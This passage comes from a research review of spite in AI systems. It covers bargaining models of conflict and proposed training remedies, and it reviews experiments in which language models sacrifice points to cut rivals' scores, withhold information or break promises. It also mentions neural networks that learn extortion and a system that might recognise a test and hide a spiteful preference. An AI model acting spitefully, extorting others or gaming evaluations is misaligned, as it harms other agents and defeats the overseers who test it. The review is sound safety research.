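Agents that care only about their own reward can also learn to cooperate, depending on whom they train against. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks, not language models, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting brings a player more reward in any single round, but both players get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

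The networks played half their games against another learning network and half against simple programs. Each program cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The networks had to work out what kind of player they faced from its moves, and they ended up cooperating with each other. When they trained only against another learning network, or received information about their opponent at the start, they ended up defecting against each other.

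Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages. They first trained a network against the simple programs, and it learned to identify an opponent's strategy during a game and respond in the most profitable way. They then froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned extortion, that is, steering the opponent into cooperating while taking the larger share of the rewards. When two extortionate networks trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating.

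The extortion in this experiment resembles instrumental punishment more than spite, because each network was rewarded only for its own payoff and pressured its opponent to play differently. Mutual defection is not evidence of spite either, since a selfish player also defects. The experiment therefore does not test whether relative scoring makes agents spiteful. It does suggest that the choice of opponents can determine whether self-interested training ends in cooperation or conflict, and a language model in self-play may play only against itself. Varied opponents alone may not be enough to produce cooperation, however, since a network trained against a flexible opponent that could not push back learned to extort it.

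### Why a spiteful system would fight more readily

Macé and colleagues describe conflict as the result of a gamble. A party that does not know what the other side will accept can demand more and risk a fight, or demand less to avoid one. Spite makes the riskier choice more attractive in two ways. A spiteful party counts the other side's losses as gains, so fighting seems less bad, and victory deprives the other side of the prize, so winning seems better.

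Suppose two AI systems are in dispute over resources worth 100. They can split them equally or fight. A fight costs each of them 20, and the winner takes everything. The following table shows how a system with spite weight s would see the choice:

| s | Perceived cost of fighting | Perceived value of winning instead of losing | Chance of winning at which it prefers a fight to an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
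| 0 | 20 | 100 | Above 70% |
| 0.25 | 15 | 125 | Above 62% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 150 | Above 57% |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | Above 50% |

The perceived cost is the system's own loss of 20 minus s times the other's loss of 20. The last column is 50% plus the perceived cost divided by the perceived value of winning.

Now suppose each side believes it has a 60% chance of winning. They cannot both be right, but each may have information the other lacks. Two selfish systems would still accept an equal split. Two systems with s = 0.5 would fight and destroy 40 of the 100. No other split would prevent the fight, because each would demand at least 53.3.

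Spite matters even more when a fight would hurt the opponent more than the spiteful system. If the fight costs the system 20 and its opponent 60, a system with s = 0.5 counts those costs as a net benefit of 10 (0.5 × 60 − 20). It would prefer fighting to an equal split if its chance of winning were above 43%, so it might start a fight that it expects to lose.

Macé and colleagues point out that spite does not by definition increase the expected costs of conflict. In the original dispute with even odds, a selfish system would accept any share of at least 30, while a system with s = 0.5 would need at least 43.3. If a selfish system and a spiteful one know each other's minimum, they can agree on any split that gives the spiteful one between 43.3 and 70. The danger is greater when both sides are spiteful or when neither knows what the other would accept.

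Macé and colleagues think conflict between AI systems would matter most if at least one was trying to do what people want. If none was, people's wishes would count for little whoever won. They also worry that spite could stop well-aligned systems from forming alliances to deter misaligned ones. Even without a dispute, a spiteful system could do great harm, since it might create suffering for its own sake.

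### Changing the training

One remedy Macé and colleagues propose is to select systems on absolute performance instead of performance relative to others. In Li and colleagues' trading games this would be a small change, because the software already calculates how much each player's goods have grown and could use that figure as the reward. In poker it would make no difference, since a player can only win what the other loses.

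Spite can still be useful as a commitment when agents are scored on their absolute payoffs. In the two-firm market, each firm's success depended only on its own profit, yet a positive spite weight was stable. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest also removing games with strategic substitutes, such as Chicken, from the training.

They also suggest rewarding agents for benefiting others. A trader whose reward is its own growth minus the other's learns to act as if s = 1, and adding half of the other's growth to the reward would reduce s to 0.5. In a zero-sum game, the same addition would halve every reward and leave the best moves unchanged.

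The more thorough option is to replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, if such tasks exist. Results so far suggest that small models would lose little. After the first stage of Li and colleagues' training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 62.5% when trained on the new games and 60.8% when trained on ordinary reasoning problems. Mistral-Nemo, a model from a different family, scored 5.8 points higher when trained on the ordinary problems.

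Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base scored 46.0% on their eight tests after training on mathematics problems alone, and about 48% after zero-sum self-play was added. This difference may not persist in larger models or with many more games. Self-play also doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers, as ordinary problems do, because the rules of the game determine who wins.

Macé and colleagues make an exception for games that serve a safety purpose. Debate, for example, depends on two AI systems competing to defend opposite answers so that a judge can more easily spot errors.

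To prevent systems from learning spite by imitation, developers could tell the people who provide examples how to behave in conflicts and filter vengeful examples out of the data. A crude filter might also remove examples of justified punishment, from which a system could learn restraint. Developers could also search for inputs that provoke conflict and penalise the system when it responds spitefully. The search could reveal a grim trigger that ordinary training never sets off, but a system that recognises the test could respond peacefully and keep its spiteful preference.

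### Whether a less spiteful system gets worse terms

The main objection to these remedies is that spite can protect the system that has it. In the dispute over 100 units, an opponent that knows the system's spite weight s, and knows the odds are even, has to offer at least 43.3 units if s = 0.5, but only 30 if s = 0. Removing the spite could therefore reduce what the system receives by up to 13.3 units. If the system is well aligned and its opponent is not, the people the system serves bear that loss.

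Macé and colleagues accept that this could happen but expect the effect to be small. Other agents may not know enough about a system's training to work out how spiteful it is, or may have already committed to a bargaining policy, so they may offer much the same terms either way. Macé and colleagues also argue that measures against spite are most likely to make a difference when alignment has failed, in which case the system that receives worse terms would be a misaligned one. They consider reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm.

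The claim that opponents will hardly react to spite is in tension with the claim that training could favour spite as a commitment, which requires opponents to react strongly. If opponents ignore spite, removing it has little downside, but training would also not favour it as a commitment. Both claims can hold only if a system's opponents in training respond to spite more than those it meets later. That is possible, since training opponents may play thousands of games against the system and later ones may meet it once. But Macé and colleagues do not state this condition.

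Opponents may also learn more about AI systems than people know about one another. A developer can publish its training methods, and anyone with a copy of a system can test how it responds to low offers. Hammond and colleagues suggest that making AI agents more transparent could reduce conflict, but it would also make it easier to find out which systems will accept poor terms.

The point about misaligned systems also has a weakness, because developers have to choose their training methods before they know whether alignment will succeed. Measures against spite would therefore also apply to systems that turn out well. Careful developers are probably more likely both to adopt these measures and to succeed at alignment. If so, the drawbacks of these measures would affect well-aligned systems more often than the reply suggests, while the most spiteful systems would come from developers who took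 no precautions.

### Punishment without spite

A system may be able to protect itself without a spiteful preference. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be able to punish others to deter bad behaviour, but not out of a desire to make the wrongdoer suffer. In the dispute over 100 units, a selfish system could adopt a known rule of fighting whenever its opponent offers less than 43.3. An opponent that believed this would offer it as much as it would offer a spiteful system with s = 0.5. But if offered an equal split, the selfish system would fight only if its chance of winning was above 70%, compared with 57% for the spiteful one.

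A selfish system faces the same problem as a selfish responder in the ultimatum game. Once an opponent has offered 35, a selfish system with an even chance of winning would do better to accept than to fight for an expected 30, so the opponent can ignore the rule.

One solution is what decision theorists call an updateless policy. The system chooses in advance the policy that would have the best overall results, given that others may anticipate it, and follows it even when a particular punishment is no longer worthwhile. Macé and colleagues say that developers should perhaps want this in principle, but that it may be difficult to train. They expect it to be hardest to train, and measures against spite to matter most, when developers have little control over a system's aims.

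The punishments would also need to be the right size. If cheating brings a gain of 10 and a cheat escapes punishment half the time, a penalty slightly above 20 removes the incentive, and a much larger one destroys more without deterring much more. A system that punishes only to deter cheating can set the penalty at this level and reduce it when its information is poor, but a system that values the harm itself has a reason to punish more harshly.

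Fixed rules can still cause destructive conflicts. If two systems each commit to accepting no less than 60 out of 100, they will fight every time, even if neither is spiteful. Hammond and colleagues list rigidity and mistaken commitments among the risks of giving AI systems the power to bind themselves. A rule that allows for errors and renegotiation reduces this risk, but gives opponents more opportunity to test how firm the rule is.

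Developers would also need to distinguish a system that follows a fixed rule to deter exploitation from a spiteful one. Macé and colleagues say that no good tests for this exist yet. Observing punishment is not enough, because the rule-following system also punishes in a final meeting, when it has nothing further to gain. A better test might let the system pay a small amount to do more harm than its rule requires, in a setting where nobody else will learn of its choice. A sufficiently spiteful system would pay, while one that wanted only to deter would not.

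## What language models do when they can lower another agent's score

Since 2025, several researchers have offered language models much the same choices that economists offer people. Most of these experiments measure cooperation or fairness. A few let a model give up some of its own points to lower another agent's score, but when a model does this, it is usually hard to tell why.

### Splitting points with a rival

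*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, December 2025) is the most direct attempt to test how language models act when they can lower another agent's score. It tested GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen 3. Each model chose one of four ways to give points to itself and another model. The experimenters then told it that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and let it change its choice. Finally, they told it which option the other model had supposedly picked and let it choose again. There were 16 combinations of standing and rival's move, and 56 pairings of models, so each payoff table produced 896 conversations.

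There were three payoff tables. The chooser's points come first, and the last row gives the spite weights at which B is the best choice. Models with lower weights should take A, and those with higher weights should take C or D.

| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 (2 behind) | 5, 7 (2 behind) | 5, 9 (4 behind) |
| B | 4, 2 (2 ahead) | 4, 1 (3 ahead) | 4, 1 (3 ahead) |
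| C | 1, −1 (2 ahead) | 2, −2 (4 ahead) | 1, −2 (3 ahead) |
| D | −3, −5 (2 ahead) | −1, −6 (5 ahead) | −3, −4 (1 ahead) |
| B is best if s is | 0.2 to 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 | 0.125 to 1 |

The tables do not match their names. In the "constant gap" table, option A leaves the chooser 2 points behind, while the other options leave it 2 points ahead. Ramamoorthy and colleagues nevertheless say that relative standing is the same for every option, so a model should take the most points. In the "increasing gap" table, the biggest lead goes with the lowest score, although they say that higher scores bring bigger leads.

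Ramamoorthy and colleagues scored each choice from 0 to 1 on three measures: how many of the available points the model gave up, how large a lead it took, and how many of the other model's points it removed. Option B in the first table scores 0.125, 1 and 0.417. The formula for the first measure gives 0 to a model that takes the most points for itself and 1 to a model that takes the fewest, even though they call the measure "self-first" and treat high values as self-interest.

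Llama 4 Maverick was the most destructive model. In the second table, it moved towards options that heavily penalised the other model, even though this lowered its own score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B at every turn in the first two tables. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed their choices in response to the other model's, and Grok-3-mini mostly tried to increase its own total. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Mistral Small as the most cooperative, with the lowest envy scores, but say it also reliably chose B. Always choosing B in the first table would give a model the maximum score for taking a lead, so their descriptions seem to rest partly on the models' explanations of their choices.

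#### Giving up 1 point to cost the other 5

A model that chooses B over A in the first table gives up 1 point and lowers the other model's score by 5. Both models still gain something, which is why Claude 3.7 Sonnet called this a "positive-sum outcome", but the total falls from 12 points to 6.

Spite would explain the choice if s is above 0.2. A preference for coming first would also explain it, because B moves the model from second place to first. So would inequality aversion, if the model gives much more weight to being behind than to being ahead (in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, if α exceeds β by more than 0.5). GPT-5-mini's stated reason for rejecting A, "leaving me worse off comparatively", fits either of the last two motives.

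A fourth explanation is that the models may have been following the prompt. Ramamoorthy and colleagues told every model that it was taking part in an evaluation scored out of 100 points, and later told it whether it was leading or lagging. A model could reasonably infer that its job was to beat the other one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called its 2-point lead "reasonable in a competitive evaluation", which sounds more like obedience than malice. This is probably the best explanation for most choices of B, but the researchers didn't test it by running a version without the evaluation.

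Moving from B to C in the first table is more revealing, because each model loses 3 points and the lead stays at 2. A model that only wants to win or dislikes being behind has no reason to do this. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe a conversation in which Qwen switched from A to C after an aggressive move by its opponent, and they call this spite-driven. Qwen gave up 4 points to reduce the other model's score by 8, when it could have gained the same lead by choosing B and giving up only 1 point. With a fixed spite weight, Qwen would need an s of at least 1 to choose C over B. But because the switch followed an aggressive move, it could equally be retaliation.

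The choice could also be a mistake. In another conversation, DeepSeek chose D in the third table, which gave it −3 points and the other model −4. DeepSeek wrote that this left the other model 1 point ahead, although −3 is higher than −4.

#### What the models said about themselves

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave models envy questionnaires adapted from ones for people. Average envy ratings ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 on a 7-point scale starting at 1. A response from Gemini 2.0 Flash described being surpassed by a lesser model as "infuriating".

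These self-reports are weak evidence of envy. The items describe the feeling for the model, for example by asking how far it agrees that another model's greater intelligence is "hard to bear". Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that models may describe emotions they do not have. The ratings also fit the models' choices poorly, since GPT-5-mini gave the highest envy ratings but was not the most destructive player. When asked directly, most models denied being envious at all.

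### Paying to punish a stranger

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 would punish a player who had divided 30 points with another. Each model was an outside observer with 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. The game was anonymous and was played only once, so punishment could bring no later benefit.

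All four models punished more often than people did. The models rarely punished an equal split, but their punishment rate jumped at a split of 16 to 14 and stayed high as splits became more unequal. They also responded less than people did to the price of punishing, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose.

The jump is evidence against generalised spite. When punishing takes 9 points from the observer, the observer needs a spite weight s above 0.6 to punish someone who kept 15 points and above 0.56 to punish someone who kept 16. A model that enjoyed harming others would therefore treat the two almost alike. A dislike of being behind doesn't explain the jump, since the observer has less than the divider in both cases. A wish to make the other two more equal doesn't explain it either, because punishment widens the gap between them from 2 points to 14. The models behaved as if they had a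 positive spite weight only towards someone who broke a rule. A system could pick up this vengeful kind of spite from human text.

Part of the effect came from asking subjects to report their emotions, which made both people and models more likely to punish. The increase was larger in three of the four models than in people. An experimenter who wants to know what a model does without this influence should therefore not ask how it feels before it decides.

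### Harm at no cost, and harm by mistake

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), eight models worked on tasks that required information held by other agents. Sending the information carried no penalty, and every model was instructed to maximise the group's success, but some still withheld it. Because they had nothing to lose by helping, even the slightest spite or indifference would be enough to explain this. A model that forgot to answer a request would produce the same result.

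*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measures behavior closer to harming others at a loss to oneself. It reports how often nine models broke a public promise when doing so lowered both their own payoff and the group's welfare. In groups of five, the average rate ranged from 3% for GPT-5 to 14% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

These figures look more like miscalculation than spite. No model did this in the public-goods game, where the effects of each choice are easy to work out. Most cases came from a fishing game and a game about whether to go to a crowded bar, where the best move depends on guessing what several others will do. GPT-5 did this in 16% of cases in the fishing game and never in the other five games.

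### What cooperation rates can show

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) is the largest comparison of models' behaviour in games. It covers 51,906 trials with 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game once.

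A low rate of cooperation is not evidence of spite, because a purely selfish model would also defect. The game is better for detecting goodwill. In Affonso's version, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If the other player cooperates, cooperating rather than defecting loses a player 2 points and gains the other 3. If the other player defects, it loses the player 1 point and gains the other 4. In the last round, nobody can reward cooperation afterwards, yet Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time. If it cares about points, it must value each point for the other player at no less than a quarter of its own. But Affonso notes that such models may not be inclined to reason about the end of a game. Gemini 3 Pro clearly did reason about it, since its cooperation fell from 86.9%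 in the first round to zero in the last, as a selfish player concerned about its reputation would do.

In Affonso's second-price auctions, the models bid close to their true values. A spiteful bidder should bid above its true value to raise the price the winner pays. This is mild evidence against spite, though truthful bidding is also the textbook answer and the models may just be repeating it.

Cooperation also changed between versions, falling from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. If competitive tendencies change as quickly, the results of *neuralFOMO* are weak evidence about newer models from the same companies.

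### The words on the buttons

Affonso gave the options arbitrary labels, and labels can change how often models cooperate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), a revision of a paper from April 2026, examines how four open models play the same dilemma. When the options were "Cooperate" and "Defect", Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round. Changing the labels to "Circle" and "Square" lowered their average cooperation rates to 52%, 36% and 47%, respectively. In six other dilemmas with neutral labels and random payoffs, the three models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

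Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also measured the probability of cooperating at different layers of the network. It rose sharply in the late layers with the original labels, but not with neutral ones. The smallest model they tested, Llama-3-8B, cooperated only 2% of the time when they named the game, but about half the time when they presented the same payoffs as an ordinary task. It seems to have defected because it recognised the prisoner's dilemma rather than because it had compared the payoffs.

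Words such as "destroy", "burn" and "punish" could easily have similar effects, so a refusal to burn might only be a reaction to the word. Neutral labels would avoid this, but Llama-3-70B never came close to an equilibrium in 48 random games that used them, so some of its choices under such labels probably reflect confusion.

### Separating preferences from errors

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published a method in October 2026 that addresses this problem. They estimate what a model values together with the ways in which it falls short of pursuing it: looking only one round ahead, discounting the future, repeating its last move, choosing imprecisely and occasionally choosing at random. Leaving out a term for the environment, their utility formula is

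utility = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × size of the gap

Here m is the weight on money, a is the altruism weight (from 0 to 1), and q is the inequality weight (from −1 to 1). A negative q represents a preference for inequality.

Because a cannot be negative, the formula rules out some spite, but not all of it. With m = 0.5, a = 0 and q = −0.5, the formula simplifies to own payoff − 0.5 × partner's payoff when the model is ahead, which is a spite weight of 0.5. When the model is behind, it simplifies to 0.5 × partner's payoff, so the model would prefer its partner to get even further ahead. With q = 0.5, the two cases swap, and the model is spiteful only when behind.

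No choice of weights makes the formula describe spite both when the model is ahead and when it is behind. The partner's payoff has a weight of ma + q when the model is ahead and ma − q when it is behind. These add up to 2ma, which is never negative, so they cannot both be below zero. The formula can therefore fit a spiteful model's choices when the model is behind, or when it is level or ahead, but not in all three of the situations that distinguish spite from other motives.

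Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games. Without instructions about what to value, all three models had altruism and inequality weights close to 0. They appear to be selfish, but a mildly spiteful model could get the same estimate because the method doesn't allow altruism weights below 0. If a spiteful model were ahead in some games and behind in others, its choices would pull the inequality weight in opposite directions, and the method might attribute the choices that the weights didn't explain to error.

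Letting a go below 0 would fix this, as would separate weights for being ahead and being behind. Two of the three games could then distinguish spite from selfishness. The exception is the public-goods game, where contributing nothing is both the selfish and the spiteful choice. In the shared-resource game, a spiteful player can lower both players' returns by extracting more than is profitable, much as a firm might flood a market to hurt its rival. In the third game, a spiteful player can withhold a contribution and risk a loss for both players.

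Other researchers also leave spite out of their measurements. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) sorts models' reasoning into prosocial and individualistic, and omits the competitive category on the grounds that the agents pursue their own payoffs. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes a standard measure that does include this category. It converts six choices between pairs of payoffs into an angle and counts anything below −12.04° as competitive. The measure would be a useful first screen, though it would not distinguish a wish to be ahead from a wish to harm.

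### A test that could tell the motives apart

None of these experiments gives a model the plain burning offer from several starting positions. It would be easy to do. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people could pay 1 token to remove 5 from the bonus of someone who had relied on a language model, and a researcher could put the same kind of offer to a model. The test needs the 1-for-6 burning offer from all three starting positions (level, behind and ahead), plus three controls:

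| Offer | Payoffs (own, other's) | What would make a model accept |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 for nothing | (10, 10) to (9, 10) | Error, or no interest in its own payoff |
| Pay 1 to give 6 | (10, 10) to (9, 16) | Goodwill |
| Pay 1 to remove 1, ahead | (10, 4) to (9, 3) | s above 1, since the lead stays the same |

The first row measures how often a model throws away a point for no reason. If it does so 4% of the time, burning another agent's points 5% of the time is little evidence of spite. Varying how many points the other agent loses for each point the model gives up, from 12 down to 1, would show whether the model has a roughly stable spite weight. A model with a spite weight of s = 0.25 should give up 1 point to destroy 6 of the other agent's points, but not to destroy 3.

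The options should have random letters for names and appear in random order. The prompt should not mention scores, evaluations, rivals or winning. Half the prompts should describe the harmful option as removing points and half should describe the other option as creating them, because this change in wording reversed people's choices in Rennes. Some prompts should multiply every payoff by 10. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five commercial models changed how much they cooperated when only the scale of the payoffs changed, although scale should make no difference.

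Each offer should come in a new conversation, with a statement that the other party cannot respond and will never meet the model again. The researcher should check afterwards that the model understood this. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that Qwen 2.5 models kept contributing in the last round of a public-goods game even when the prompt explicitly identified it as the last. A model that ignores such a statement might punish as if the interaction would continue.

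The researcher could also test for obedience by repeating the offers with a prompt about a scored evaluation, like the one in *neuralFOMO*, and measuring how much more the model burns. To test for retaliation, the researcher could have the other party start ahead, either because it had taken points from the model or because of a random draw, and compare how much the model burns in each case with the payoffs kept the same.

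Points may have no value to a model, in which case giving up 1 point would be a poor measure of sacrifice. A more realistic version could use something the model needs for a task, such as a limited number of searches, and let it give up one of its own to cancel six of another agent's.

#### Before and after competitive training

A researcher could find out whether competition makes models spiteful by testing them for spite before and after training. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) already compares Qwen3 models without game training, after training on examples of play, and after further training on who won. The last stage raised their ratings across 17 competitive games by 80 points for the smallest model and by 42 and 39 for the two larger ones. Those ratings measure skill, so they don't show whether the models also became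 more willing to harm others.

A fair test of whether rewarding victory makes a model spiteful needs several copies of the same starting model. One copy would be rewarded for gaining more than its opponent in trading games, another would be rewarded for its own gain in the same games, and a third would train for as long on mathematics problems. If rewarding victory creates spite, the first copy should lower another agent's score more than the second does, even when it is already ahead and nothing in the prompt resembles a game. If it does so only when the prompt mentions winning, it has learned to compete when asked.

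The test should measure more than answers to plain offers. In the Qwen3 experiment, training improved performance in hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, in bargaining, but did not significantly change performance in games with simple payoff tables. Abels and colleagues likewise found that models' choices in one-off tasks did not reliably predict what they did in games. Competitive training could therefore change how a model bargains without changing its answers to a plain offer. A second part of the test could have each copy negotiate over 10 units and record which profitable deals it turns down, including deals that would leave it ahead of the other agent.
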